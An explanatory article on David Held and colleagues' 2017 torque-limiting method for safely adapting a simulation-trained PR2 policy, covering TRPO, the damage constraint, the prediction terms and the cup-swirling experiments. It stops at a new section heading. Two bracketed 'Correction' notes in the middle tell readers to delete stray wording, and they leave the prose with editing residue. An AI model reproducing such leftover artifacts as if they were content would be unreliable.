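# Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer: David Held's 2017 method for adapting a simulated policy on a real robot

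## Why a robot trained in simulation can be dangerous while it adapts

Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer is a method for a robot arm that has learned a task in simulation and must keep learning in the real world. It starts with a low limit on how hard the arm's motors may push, then raises or lowers that limit depending on how often the arm breaks a safety rule. The aim is to keep the average damage at every stage of learning below a level that the designer picks beforehand.

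Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, tested their method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, which had to swirl a full cup in a circle without spilling. The task also illustrates most of what can go wrong while a robot is learning.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program gets better at a task by trying things and receiving a score. The *state* is the arm's situation at a given moment. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field's vocabulary, gives joint angles and velocities as the example for a robot; for the cup, the direction the hand points also matters. The *action* is what the program does next, here a torque (a twisting force, measured in newton-metres) for each of the arm's seven joints. A twentieth of a second later, the program receives a *reward*, a number that is higher when the hand is going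 round its circle as it should.

The program tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Held and colleagues multiply each reward by 0.95 for every step of delay, so a reward one second away counts a bit more than a third as much as an immediate one.

The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. Here it is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's internal numbers, called parameters. A *rollout* (or episode) is one run of the policy from a starting position, such as ten seconds of swirling. The algorithm collects a batch of rollouts, identifies which actions led to better returns than usual, shifts the policy towards those actions, and repeats the process with a new batch.

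Even if the reward penalizes tilting, the penalty has no effect until the cup tilts. The algorithm learns from what happened in the rollouts, so some of them have to include bad swirls.

### Random torques, and a cap on each update

The policy is Gaussian, meaning that in each state it gives a bell curve of possible torques for each joint, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The computer draws the actual torque at random from that curve. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) used a common form of this policy, in which the network computes the mean from the state, while the spread is a separate number for each action and is the same in every state. The randomness allows exploration by giving the algorithm different movements to compare.

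Drawing torques at random is also hazardous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mean torque for a joint is 1 newton-metre and the standard deviation σ is 0.5. About 2% of draws will then be above 2 newton-metres, twice the intended torque. A robot with seven such joints, each drawing twenty times a second, makes 140 draws a second, so some joint would get more than double its intended torque about three times a second.

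After each batch the algorithm moves the bell curves, and it needs some measure of how far it has moved them. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take an action from the old policy, divide its probability under the old policy by its probability under the new one, and take the logarithm; the KL divergence is the average of that number over the old policy's actions. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) writes it, for an old policy π and a new policy π′ in state s, as

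D_KL(π‖π′)[s] = E_{a∼π} [ log( π(a|s) / π′(a|s) ) ]

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical. For two Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, it is (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2σ², so it depends on how far the mean has moved relative to σ. A shift of 0.1 newton-metres in the mean therefore produces a larger divergence for a precise policy than for a noisy one.

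Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced and that Held and colleagues use, puts a cap on this quantity. Each update solves the problem

maximise E[ (π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · A(s,a) ], subject to E[ D_KL(π_old‖π_new) ] ≤ δ

A(s,a) is the *advantage*, which is how much better action a is than the old policy's average in state s. The first line rewards making good actions more likely. The second stops the policy from changing too much in one step, and the policies that satisfy it form the "trust region". *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this family of methods as improving a policy "while changing it in a controlled way".

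The step size is capped because all the data come from the old policy. The estimate of improvement assumes that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one, which is nearly true after a small step but may be quite false after a large one.

Schulman and colleagues set δ to 0.01 for their simulated walking and swimming robots. If only one torque changes, its mean can then move by about 0.14 standard deviations, or 0.07 newton-metres in the invented example. If all seven joints move, each can move less, because their divergences add up. Held and colleagues also used 0.01 in simulation, but raised it to 0.05 once the policy was in its new environment so that it would adapt quickly. That allows a shift of about 0.32 standard deviations, so the steps are largest at the stage where a mistake can break something.

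How much protection does the cap give? Less than one might think, IMO-style contest aside.

 

[Correction: the last sentence should read only "Less than one might think." The words after the comma are a slip and should be deleted.]

The theory behind TRPO requires limiting the divergence in every state. Schulman and colleagues found this impractical because it requires a huge number of constraints, so they limited the average over the visited states instead. On the one task where they could run both versions, balancing a pole on a cart, the two achieved similar returns. But limiting the average still allows the policy to change a lot in rare states, as long as it changes little in common ones. For a competent swirling policy, the rare states are the ones where the cup is already tipping.

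The cap also limits changes to the policy, not what happens to the cup. Schulman and colleagues report that the algorithm occasionally took large steps that caused "a catastrophic degradation of performance" when it lacked a final check, which shrinks each step until the estimate improves and the divergence is within the cap. In a simulator, such a step wastes computing time. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which Held co-wrote, gives a worst-case bound on how much return one such update can lose, but it doesn't bound the damage the update can cause.

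Held's method needs the cap, δ, to predict how much more often the arm might break its safety rule after an update. Proximal Policy Optimization, a later variant of TRPO, replaces the hard limit with a penalty or a clipping rule, so it has no δ to use in that prediction.

### The sim-to-real gap

Learning this way takes a lot of practice. Two of the robots in the TRPO experiments, a hopper and a walker, trained for 200 updates of a million timesteps each. At twenty timesteps a second, the PR2 would need nearly four months of continuous swirling to get that much practice, so it makes sense to do most of the learning in a simulator.

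A policy can behave differently on a real robot than in simulation because of the *sim-to-real gap*, the differences between the simulator and the physical world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews the causes in detail. Simulators usually treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, while real ones bend and vibrate. Friction and mass are hard to measure and can change over time. Real motors respond with a lag, and a sagging battery lowers the torque they can deliver. Contact between objects is especially hard to model. A policy can even do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, and its good score is then little evidence that it will work on the real robot.

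If the real joints have more friction than the simulated ones, a torque that carried the cup smoothly in simulation may leave the real arm stuck, and a slightly larger torque may jerk it free. If the real arm is lighter than the simulated one, the same torque swings it further. In both cases, the arm reaches positions and speeds that were rare in training, where there is little reason to trust the policy's next action.

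Held and colleagues discuss two common ways to avoid the danger. One is to let the robot learn in an isolated area with nothing important to break. They object that such an area differs from the place where the robot will work. A robot meant to work alongside people would train without them and could behave in unexpected and dangerous ways when they appear.

One way to reduce the danger of training on a real robot is to train in simulation and make the simulator as faithful as possible. Some differences will still remain, so the policy may not work properly on the real robot, which then has to relearn part of the task. The danger that simulation was supposed to remove returns during this relearning. It is present on the first run, because the policy was trained for a slightly different arm, and after each update, because the new policy may be worse than the old one. "Probabilistically Safe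 Policy Transfer" gives the example of a self-driving car or quadrotor that suddenly adapts its parameters in a way that makes it crash into a pedestrian.

I think the argument still holds, although simulation has come a long way since.

 

[Correction: that sentence should begin "The argument still holds", without the first person.]

The best-known remedy is domain randomization, or training in many simulated worlds with different masses, frictions and delays, in the hope that the real world falls within that range. Aljalbout and colleagues say it contributed to dexterous robot hands, four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing, but they also say that no simulator is perfect and that a failed transfer can endanger the robot and people nearby.

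Their practical strategies include running the robot slowly at first, because slow movements are less sensitive to errors in the model. This resembles Held's approach but has a different motive. They also point out that safety mechanisms can widen the gap between simulation and reality, since a policy may never have been trained with them. Held and colleagues varied one such mechanism, the torque limit, during simulated training for that reason.

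### What earlier research had left open

Held worked on self-driving cars before turning to this problem. Held's CV lists a Stanford doctorate (2012–2016), with work on perception for autonomous driving, and a postdoctoral year at Berkeley's Robot Learning Lab (2016–2017). Pieter Abbeel, a co-author of TRPO, was the senior colleague on this project at Berkeley. Held and colleagues published the method in May 2017 at ICRA, a large robotics conference, with Held as first author.

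Held and his colleagues took their safety terms from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sorts accidents in machine learning into five research problems, two of which apply here. The random torques raise the problem of *safe exploration*, which is how a learning system can try things out without doing harm that outweighs what it learns. The move from the simulated arm to the real one raises the problem of *distributional shift*, in which a system meets inputs unlike those in its training and may act badly on them with full confidence.

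Amodei and colleagues noted that engineers often use hard-coded rules, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. A similar rule for the cup would trigger an emergency stop at a certain tilt. But stopping is not always harmless, as they remark about a robot carrying a heavy box, and a sudden halt could well spill a full cup. They also suggested learning about danger in simulation and then exploring more cautiously in the real world, which is close to what Held and colleagues built.

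Research on policy transfer mostly aimed to reduce the number of samples a robot needs in a new environment. Held and colleagues objected that this research left out what might happen when the policy first runs there, before any adaptation. A robot that needs fewer samples has fewer chances to spill something, but its first few rollouts could still be the worst.

Research on constrained learning had addressed safety with methods that maximise return subject to a constraint, such as a limit on the variance of the return or a requirement that every state remain reachable from every other. Held and colleagues objected that these methods guaranteed the constraint only at the optimal solution. For example, a heavy enough penalty for tilting will produce a finished policy that keeps the cup upright, but it doesn't limit the number of spills while the robot is learning.

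This was somewhat too sweeping as a description of the whole field. Amodei and colleagues had already listed methods that restrict exploration as it happens, for example by staying in a region where every action is reversible, or by satisfying a separate safety function with high probability. They described applying these ideas to recent, more advanced learning systems as work still to do. So the problem left open in 2017 was the narrower one of keeping damage low at every update for a neural-network policy on a physical arm.

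Held and colleagues proposed that a robot in a new environment should start with a low torque limit, which is raised only after the robot has shown that it is safe enough. This assumes that a robot does less damage when it breaks its safety rule at low torque than at high torque. They considered only harm from high torques, whether to the arm itself, the object in its hand or something nearby, and did not present the method as a complete solution to robot safety. The limit has to rise at some point because a weak arm takes longer to finish its task and usually earns a lower return.

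## How the method defines safety and sets the torque limit

Held and colleagues start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning, a high return R, and attach a condition to it:

maximise E[R | π], subject to E[d | π] ≤ D_safe

Here d is the nonnegative damage the robot does in one timestep, and E is an average over everything random, including the robot's surroundings and its randomly drawn torques. The designer picks the damage limit, D_safe. For a self-driving car, Held and colleagues suggest fewer than 0.1 major accidents per 100 million miles.

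The robot has no sensor for damage, so it can't check this condition directly. The method therefore replaces damage with one quantity the robot can measure and one it can control.

### From damage to torque

The measurable quantity comes from a safety constraint, u(s) ≤ u_lim, where u is some function of the robot's state. For the cup, u is the angle between the hand and straight down, and u_lim is the largest angle at which there is no risk of spilling. Call a violation U and its probability p_u, the unsafety rate. The average damage then splits into two parts:

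E[d] = p_u · E[d | U] + (1 − p_u) · E[d | not U]

Held and colleagues assume that damage happens only during violations, so the second part is zero. If d_max is the most damage that a violation can do, then

E[d] ≤ p_u · d_max

Learning should bring p_u down eventually, but a torque limit can bring d_max down at once. The robot cuts any command beyond T_lim back to T_lim, in either direction and with the same limit for every joint. Under a limit of 1 newton-metre (N·m), a command of 2 becomes 1 and a command of −2 becomes −1. Held and colleagues then assume that the worst damage is proportional to the limit, d_max = α · T_lim. Dividing by α, and writing D_safe for what was D_safe/α, gives the damage constraint that the algorithm uses:

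p_u · T_lim ≤ D_safe

With D_safe at 0.5, the arm may break its safety rule all the time at 0.5 N·m, half the time at 1 N·m, or a sixth of the time at 3 N·m.

Removing α also means that D_safe is measured in newton-metres. Converting 0.5 N·m into damage, such as spilled almonds or broken cups, requires measuring α, which Held and colleagues left outside the scope of their work. A designer can therefore keep a robot under D_safe without knowing how much damage that limit allows.

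### The penalty in the reward

The torque limit makes violations less harmful. To make them less frequent, Held and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward:

r′ = r − λ · max(0, u(s) − u′_lim)²

The penalty is zero up to a threshold u′_lim, then grows with the square of the excess. The threshold is at or below the real limit, u_lim, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The idea is to raise both λ and the threshold during training, until the threshold reaches u_lim and the final policy earns the best return it can without violations.

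A small calculation shows why λ has to grow. If tilting the cup x degrees past the threshold earns an extra reward of b·x, perhaps because the arm can swirl faster, the net gain is b·x − λx². This is largest at x = b/(2λ), which is above zero for any finite λ. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, makes the general point that a smooth penalty such as a quadratic typically matches the original constraint only as its weight goes to infinity. However, large weights can make the learning signal noisier and the policy too cautious. In the cup experiments, Held and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and the threshold to zero, so the penalty began at the slightest tilt. This leaves some margin before the real limit, but the policy can still gain reward by tilting the cup a little.

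Even an ideal penalty protects only at convergence, meaning once learning has settled. The torque limit is there for the policies that come before.

### A limit on an average

"Probabilistically", in the method's name, means that the constraint bounds an average, so it permits rare severe damage if enough harmless running offsets it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which meets a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. *SteinGate* (2026) describes the same weakness in safety-critical applications.

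This also happened in simulated navigation tasks, where Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms with a cost budget of 25. Only Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) met the budget on average, with a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139.

Held and colleagues average over timesteps, so p_u also doesn't show how far the cup tips or how the unsafe time is spread across episodes. Each batch they collected after transfer had five episodes of 200 timesteps. If the cup is upside down for one whole episode and upright in the other four, p_u is 0.2. It is also 0.2 if the cup tips just past the limit for two seconds in each of the five episodes.

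Unlike a plain limit on average cost, the torque limit caps the damage from any single violation at α · T_lim, if damage really depends on torque. This cap rises as the robot improves, and a violation at 3 N·m can do six times as much damage as one at 0.5 N·m. A robot that is doing well therefore has fewer violations, but each may be worse.

### Testing the premises

Whether damage happens only during violations, as the method assumes, depends on what u measures. A limit on tilt mainly protects the object in the hand and does little to protect the arm or things nearby. A hand that points straight down can still hit a person, and the formula counts that as zero damage. Even spilling can happen without a violation. If the cup held water and the arm accelerated it sideways at 3 metres per second squared, the water's surface would settle at a slope of about 17 degrees while the cup stayed upright.

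The designer has to think of such cases beforehand, because the method relies on the designer to choose u, u_lim and D_safe. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, cite the difficulty of engineering constraints by hand as a reason to learn them from expert demonstrations. Their method learns a model of how the system moves near the demonstrations, then uses it to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward. Because the expert didn't choose this behaviour, the method treats it as evidence of what the constraint forbids. For example, if an expert swirls the cup slowly when a faster, more tilted swirl would earn more reward, that is evidence of a tilt limit. The method requires a near-optimal expert, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only in simulation. It would help the designer choose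 u, but someone would still have to decide how much damage is acceptable.

*An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains how ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people, handles collisions. The specification treats the tissue of a body part as a spring of stiffness k that can tolerate a force of at most F_max. The tissue can then safely store an energy of F_max²/(2k), and the robot's kinetic energy at contact must be low enough to stay within that limit. Kinetic energy depends on the arm's effective mass and the square of its speed, so torque matters only through the motion it produces, and damage need not be proportional to it.

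How collision energy varies with torque depends on the accident. If a constant torque swings a frictionless joint from rest through a fixed angle, the final kinetic energy is the torque times the angle, so the linear premise is right. If the same torque acts for a fixed time, the speed is proportional to the torque and the energy to its square. The energy absorbed also depends on what the arm hits. Zanella and colleagues note that a body part that is free to recoil absorbs only part of the robot's energy, while one trapped against a table may absorb nearly all of it. If the robot and a hand have equal effective masses, the hand absorbs twice as much energy when trapped as when free, at the same speed.

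Held and colleagues say their method doesn't depend on the linear form, and that a designer can substitute another function or limit velocity instead of torque. They are right about the algebra. If damage grows with the square of torque, for example, the limit becomes T_lim = √(D_safe/p_u). But the designer has to know which function is right. If damage is quadratic, someone who measured α at 1 N·m and assumed a linear function would allow three times the intended damage at 3 N·m.

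A low torque limit can also cause harm itself. In *Requirements for Using the Safety-Related Function STO*, part of a manual for motor drives, Schneider Electric warns that a load may fall when a safety function removes the motor's torque, and calls for an external brake wherever holding the load is a safety goal. Robot arms can have the same problem. According to *A passively safe and gravity-counterbalanced anthropomorphic robot arm*, lifting an arm against its own weight may use all the available torque.

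The PR2 largely avoids this. Willow Garage's *PR2 User Manual* (2012) describes springs in the shoulder that carry the arm's weight, so the motors need only hold the payload. The normal torque limits are 30 N·m for the shoulder, elbow and forearm joints and 10 N·m for the wrist, and the arm doesn't collapse at a small fraction of these limits. But a 200-gram cup half a metre out from a joint needs about 1 N·m to hold it up, so a limit of 0.65 N·m would let it sink.

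With a heavier load, or an arm without springs, the safety mechanism could backfire, because a lower torque limit would cause more tilting, which would raise p_u and lower the limit again. Held and colleagues write p_u as a function of both the policy and the torque limit, but the only drawbacks of a low limit they discuss are slower work, lower reward and slower learning. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Held and three co-authors wrote that the assumptions behind this earlier work "restrict the applicability" of the method, but they didn't say which assumptions they meant.

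### The algorithm

Held and colleagues turn the damage constraint into a loop:

1. Set T_lim to a starting value below D_safe.
2. Run a batch of rollouts with the current policy and the current limit.
3. Update the policy with TRPO, under its KL cap δ.
4. Measure p_u as the fraction of timesteps in the batch that violated the safety constraint.
5. Predict the unsafety rate of the next batch: p_u′ = p_u + Δ1 + Δ2.
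6. Set T_lim = D_safe / p_u′ and go back to step 2.

The starting value of T_lim keeps the first batch within the safety limit, because p_u · T_lim can't exceed D_safe even if every timestep is a violation. The runs on the real PR2 used a higher starting value. The arm had so much friction that Held and colleagues started T_lim at 1.8 N·m, with D_safe at 1.3, so the first batch was within the limit only if p_u was at most 72%.

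Step 5 is needed because the measured p_u describes the old policy under the old torque limit, while the next batch will use a new policy and a new limit. Δ1 accounts for the change of limit and Δ2 for the change of policy. Adding them is safe because the probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

**Δ1.** Raising the limit makes no difference to a command that was already within it. It changes only the commands that the old limit was cutting down. Δ1 is the probability of such a command, averaged over the states in the last batch:

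Δ1 = E_s[ P(|T| > T_lim) ]

where T is the torque that the policy asked for. In the worst case all of these commands lead to violations once the arm can carry them out more fully, and p_u rises by Δ1.

**Δ2.** After an update, the bell curve of torques in each state has moved. The old and new curves overlap, and Δ2 is the share of the probability that lies outside the overlap. Held and colleagues assume that the variance stays about the same and that TRPO uses its whole allowance. The KL divergence is then (μ₁ − μ₂)²/2σ² = δ, so the mean moves by σ√(2δ). Two equal bell curves that far apart overlap by 2Φ(−√(δ/2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. This leaves

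Δ2 = 1 − 2Φ(−√(δ/2))

Δ2 no longer depends on μ or σ, so it is the same in every state and after every update. It is about 0.056 when δ = 0.01 and about 0.126 when δ = 0.05, the δ that Held and colleagues used after transfer. Raising δ from 0.01 to 0.05 to learn faster therefore adds 0.07 to the predicted unsafety rate. A constant Δ2 also caps the torque limit. With D_safe at 0.5 and δ at 0.05, the limit can't exceed 0.5/0.126, or just under 4 N·m, even for a policy that never breaks the rule.

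The assumption of equal variance affects the result slightly. *Constrained Policy Optimization* uses Pinsker's inequality, which doesn't require that assumption and bounds the share that can move by √(δ/2), or 0.158 for δ = 0.05.

In their experiments, Held and colleagues also capped increases in the torque limit, but not decreases, at 5% per update. Raising the limit from 0.1 N·m to 3 N·m therefore takes at least 70 updates.

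### A worked example

Suppose a single joint has D_safe = 0.5, a current torque limit of 1 N·m and δ = 0.05, and that in every state the policy's output torque has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 N·m. The limit is then two standard deviations from the mean, and the policy's output exceeds it about 4.6% of the time.

| Measured p_u | Δ1 | Δ2 | Predicted p_u′ | D_safe / p_u′ | New limit |
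| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.046 | 0.126 | 0.37 | 1.35 N·m | 1.05 N·m |
| 0.6 | 0.046 | 0.126 | 0.77 | 0.65 N·m | 0.65 N·m |

In the first row, the formula would allow a 35% increase, but the cap reduces it to 5%. The cap sets the new limit whenever p_u is below about 0.31. When p_u is above about 0.33, the limit falls.

In the second row, the arm has already broken the damage constraint, since 0.6 × 1 is more than 0.5. The algorithm allows a limit of 1 N·m only if it predicts an unsafety rate of at most 0.5, so its previous prediction must have been too low. Lowering the limit to 0.65 N·m corrects the error for the next batch, but the damage in this batch has already happened.

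The formula for Δ1 covers one torque, but the PR2's arm has seven joints. If the torques for all seven followed this bell curve independently, at least one would exceed the limit about 28% of the time. With that figure as Δ1, the limit in the first row would fall to 0.83 N·m instead of rising. Δ2 needs no correction because TRPO's cap applies to all seven torques together.

### How conservative the predictions are

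The estimates are conservative, as Held and colleagues say. They count every changed torque as a violation, though many would be harmless, and Δ1 is the same whether the limit rises by 1% or by 50%. If p_u stays at 0.2 in the first row, the next batch has p_u · T_lim = 0.21, less than half of what D_safe allows.

"Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer" uses the same Δ1 when the limit falls, and also calls this conservative, because a tighter limit never allows a torque that the old one would have blocked. That is true, but the choice is conservative only if weaker torques are no less safe. When the limit drops from 1 to 0.65 N·m in the example, the robot reduces about a fifth of its commands by more than before, yet Δ1 is still 0.046. If some of those commands were holding the cup upright, the prediction is too low.

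A larger gap comes from an approximation that Held and colleagues acknowledge. Both predictions use the states from the last batch, as if the next batch would visit the same ones. TRPO uses the same approximation, which Schulman and colleagues show is correct to first order. Their result doesn't establish how small a step has to be, and Held and colleagues added the 5% cap to keep the visited states from changing much.

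The approximation that the robot visits the same states as before is awkward for the unsafety rate, p_u, because the state determines whether the cup is tilted too far. If the states were the same, p_u could not change. Δ1 and Δ2 make more sense as bounds on what the changed torques can do within a single timestep, starting from states the robot already reaches. Neither term accounts for a changed torque that tips the cup slightly and leads to a spill half a second later.

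## What the experiments on the PR2 showed

Held and colleagues tested the method only on the cup-swirling task, first with a simulated PR2 and then with a real one. They don't give the tilt limit in degrees, so a violation could be anything from a slight lean to a cup nearly on its side.

The hand already holds the cup and should touch nothing else, so the tests cover spills but not collisions, and Held and colleagues report no contact forces. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) don't count tasks with a fixed grasp like this one as contact-rich. For contact-rich tasks, such as polishing or inserting a peg, they define safety through limits on the contact force, its rate of change and its impulse.

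### Training before the transfer

The policy's inputs are the left arm's joint angles and velocities, the direction the hand points, and the current torque limit. The network has three hidden layers of 64 units and about 10,000 parameters, which is very small by current standards.

Held and colleagues trained the policy with TRPO in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using batches of 50 ten-second episodes. Each episode started from a random arm position so that the policy wouldn't depend on a particular starting point. They also varied the torque limit during training and gave it to the policy as an input. Without that input, the same command in the same observed state could move the arm by very different amounts. They say the method works without it, but that including it made learning faster after the transfer.

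After the transfer, the method used smaller batches of five episodes, so the robot swirled for only 50 seconds before each change to the policy and the torque limit.

### A much lighter arm

In the simulated tests, Held and colleagues moved the policy to an arm with masses and damping 10 to 100 times lower than in training, and moments of inertia ten times lower. If nothing else resists the motion, the same torque then gives a joint ten times the acceleration.

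Held and his colleagues set D_safe to 0.5, started the torque limit at 0.1 N·m and let it rise to at most 3 N·m. They compared this adaptive method with a fixed limit of 3 N·m, at which the expected damage exceeds D_safe whenever p_u is above about 0.17. Both methods often broke the safety rule in the early batches, so the expected damage with the fixed limit was far above D_safe. The adaptive method's expected damage, averaged over five runs with different random seeds, stayed below D_safe.

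Much of this difference comes from how Held and colleagues define expected damage, as p_u · T_lim. If both arms tilt the cup too far 20% of the time, the expected damage is 0.6 at 3 N·m and 0.02 at 0.1 N·m, so the plot would show a thirtyfold difference even if the two arms spilled the same amount.

The early batches also couldn't have been unsafe by this measure. Since the torque limit can rise by only 5% per update, it stays below 0.5 N·m for the first 33 batches, or about 27 minutes of swirling. Until then, p_u · T_lim is below D_safe even if every timestep is a violation, so the method's predictions only matter after that.

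A fixed torque limit of 0.5 N·m would have been a harder baseline to beat, because it can never break the damage constraint and needs no predictions. The reason to prefer an adaptive limit is that an arm allowed more torque should swirl better, but Held and colleagues plot only the torque limit and the expected damage, not the return.

A rising torque limit is some evidence of improvement. The limit can reach 3 N·m only if the predicted unsafety rate is at most 0.167. The allowance for the policy update, Δ2, accounts for 0.126 of that, so the measured p_u must be about 0.04 or less. But a policy that holds the cup upright and barely moves it would also meet that condition.

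In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in recent robot policies on simulated household tasks. Policies with no training on the tasks appeared safe in 78–83% of rollouts, but they broke a safety rule in 30–54% of the rollouts where they engaged with the task at all. Nothing suggests that the PR2 policy was idle in this way, but a plot of return would have shown whether it was.

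### Removing the predictions

The method sets the torque limit by predicting how far p_u might rise. Δ1 accounts for the change in the limit, and Δ2 for the change in the policy. Held and colleagues ran three reduced versions, one without Δ1, one without Δ2 and one without either, again with five seeds each. All three exceeded D_safe, while the full method stayed within it. The researchers conclude that both predictions are necessary.

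Each term leaves room for p_u to rise before the next batch breaks the damage constraint. In the earlier single-joint example, where Δ1 is 0.046 and Δ2 is 0.126, and ignoring the 5% cap, the room is:

| Version | Rise in p_u that the next batch can absorb |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.17 |
| Without Δ1 | 0.126 |
| Without Δ2 | 0.046 |
| Without either | 0 |

The version without either term aims exactly at the limit, so any rise in p_u breaks the constraint, and its failure is unsurprising. The other two failures are more informative because they suggest that p_u sometimes rose further than either term alone allows for.

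This is good evidence that the method needs a safety margin, but weaker evidence for the way it calculates one. Δ2 is the same number after every update, so dropping it just makes the margin smaller. Adding a constant 0.2 to p_u, with no theory behind it, might have worked just as well. Held and colleagues didn't try that or compare their method with another safe-learning algorithm.

Five seeds are also few for ranking versions that differ by such small margins. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of TRPO on a simulated running task that differed only in their random seeds. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). TRPO was steadier on some other tasks, and may be steady on the cup task too. The ranking of the reduced versions might depend on the seeds, but the large early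 gap between the adaptive limit and the fixed 3 N·m limit doesn't.

### When batches are small

Held and colleagues also ran the full method with four different values of D_safe. The method adjusted the torque limit for each value, but in some trials the measured expected damage exceeded D_safe. They attribute this to the policy's randomness in small batches, and say that with larger batches the damage stayed within D_safe in all their experiments. They don't say how large those batches were.

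The explanation is plausible because nearby timesteps are correlated. A cup that is tipped at one timestep is usually still tipped a twentieth of a second later. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that robot trials may also be correlated, for example through continuous operation. If the 1,000 timesteps in a batch were independent, a true p_u of 0.2 would come with a standard error of 0.013. In the extreme case, where each episode is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, the batch contains only five independent observations and the standard error is 0.18, which is as large as the full method's margin in the example above. The real standard error lies between these two figures.

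The experiment uses the measured p_u both to set the next torque limit and to judge whether the method worked, so the error in that measurement affects both. A batch may fall above or below the limit on p_u by chance.

Larger batches help with both problems but make the robot slower to react. A batch of 50 episodes, the size used in training, takes more than eight minutes, and the torque limit can't fall until the batch is over, even if the policy has become dangerous. Held and colleagues chose five episodes so the policy would adapt quickly. Their conclusion that the method keeps expected damage below the limit "at every iteration" is therefore too strong for batches of that size.

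### Adjustments for the real arm

The simulated test arm was lighter and less damped than the one in training. The real PR2 instead appeared to have much more friction than the training arm. Held and colleagues started the torque limit at 1.8 N·m, above a D_safe of 1.3, and raised all the policy's torques by 30%. They also halved the policy's variance so that random torques would cause fewer unsafe actions.

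The extra torque partly cancels the effect of the lower variance. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by 29%, but multiplying every torque by 1.3 raises it. If the increase applied to the torques after the random draw, their standard deviation was only about 8% lower than before.

Held and colleagues ran the method three times with different seeds, and expected damage stayed below 1.3 each time. With that starting limit, the plotted results imply that p_u was no more than about 0.72 in the first batch. So the pre-trained policy was good enough to keep expected damage within its limit from the start, but a worse policy might have exceeded it before the method made its first adjustment. The plot doesn't include runs with a fixed limit for comparison.

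Friction also makes the expected damage harder to interpret on the real robot. Willow Garage warns that the PR2 calculates joint torque from motor current by assuming a lossless transmission, so friction limits the accuracy of its torque commands. The torque limit therefore applies to the torque the computer requests, and the joint may deliver less. If friction absorbs 1.5 N·m, a limit of 1.8 N·m leaves 0.3 N·m to move the arm, and a limit of 2.4 N·m leaves 0.9 N·m. Raising the limit from 1.8 to 2.4 N·m would then triple the torque available for motion, but the possible damage in the formula would rise by only a third.

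### Counting almonds

In one experiment, Held and colleagues measured harm directly by filling the cup with almonds and counting how many fell out while the real arm ran for 10,000 timesteps (8.3 minutes). Over five repeats, the arm spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with their method and 18.2 with no torque limits. They report that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05) but don't name the test or give the spread.

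This is the best evidence for the method because it doesn't depend on p_u · T_lim being a good measure of damage. But the result is modest, since the aim was to swirl a full cup without spilling and the arm still spilled almost one almond a minute.

Researchers still count spills, although the measure may look crude. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that calculates damage from contact forces, heat and liquids. For contact, it adds up the forces on an object, subtracts a threshold that depends on the object's fragility, and counts only the excess as damage, so light touches do no harm however often they happen. A real robot can't observe this quantity directly. When Balaji and colleagues moved their policies to one, they therefore recorded toppled objects and water spilled on a laptop, running ten trials per method for each of two tasks.

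The almond test had five trials per method. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues write in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) that tests of robot manipulation are often limited to 10–60 trials, and that common statistical tests designed for large samples lose their guarantees when data are scarce. The averages imply 130 spilled almonds in total, but one bad tilt can spill several at once, so the number of trials is a better measure of the evidence than the number of almonds.

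The comparison condition probably had some limits too. According to *Joint Safety Limits Explained*, a page of the PR2's software documentation, the robot's controller reduces any command beyond a joint's built-in limit and resists motion above a set speed. Unless Held and colleagues turned these protections off, the "no torque limits" condition still had the PR2's normal limits of 10 to 30 N·m.

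The adaptive condition's torque limit was much lower than that throughout. If it started at 1.8 N·m and the robot learned in batches of five episodes, as in the other real-world runs, 10,000 timesteps allowed ten batches, and the 5% cap kept the limit below 2.8 N·m. The test therefore compares a low limit with a high one and doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting the limit. To isolate it, Held and colleagues would have needed a third condition with the limit fixed at 1.8 N·m. If the robot had also spilled about eight almonds in that condition, the low torque alone could explain the improvement.

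## How it compares with Constrained Policy Optimization and later methods

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) appeared online in May 2017, the same month as the torque-limit method. Held and Abbeel worked on both, and Joshua Achiam of UC Berkeley was CPO's first author. Both methods aim to keep a robot safe at every update, and CPO does this by building the safety rule into the update.

### Costs with limits

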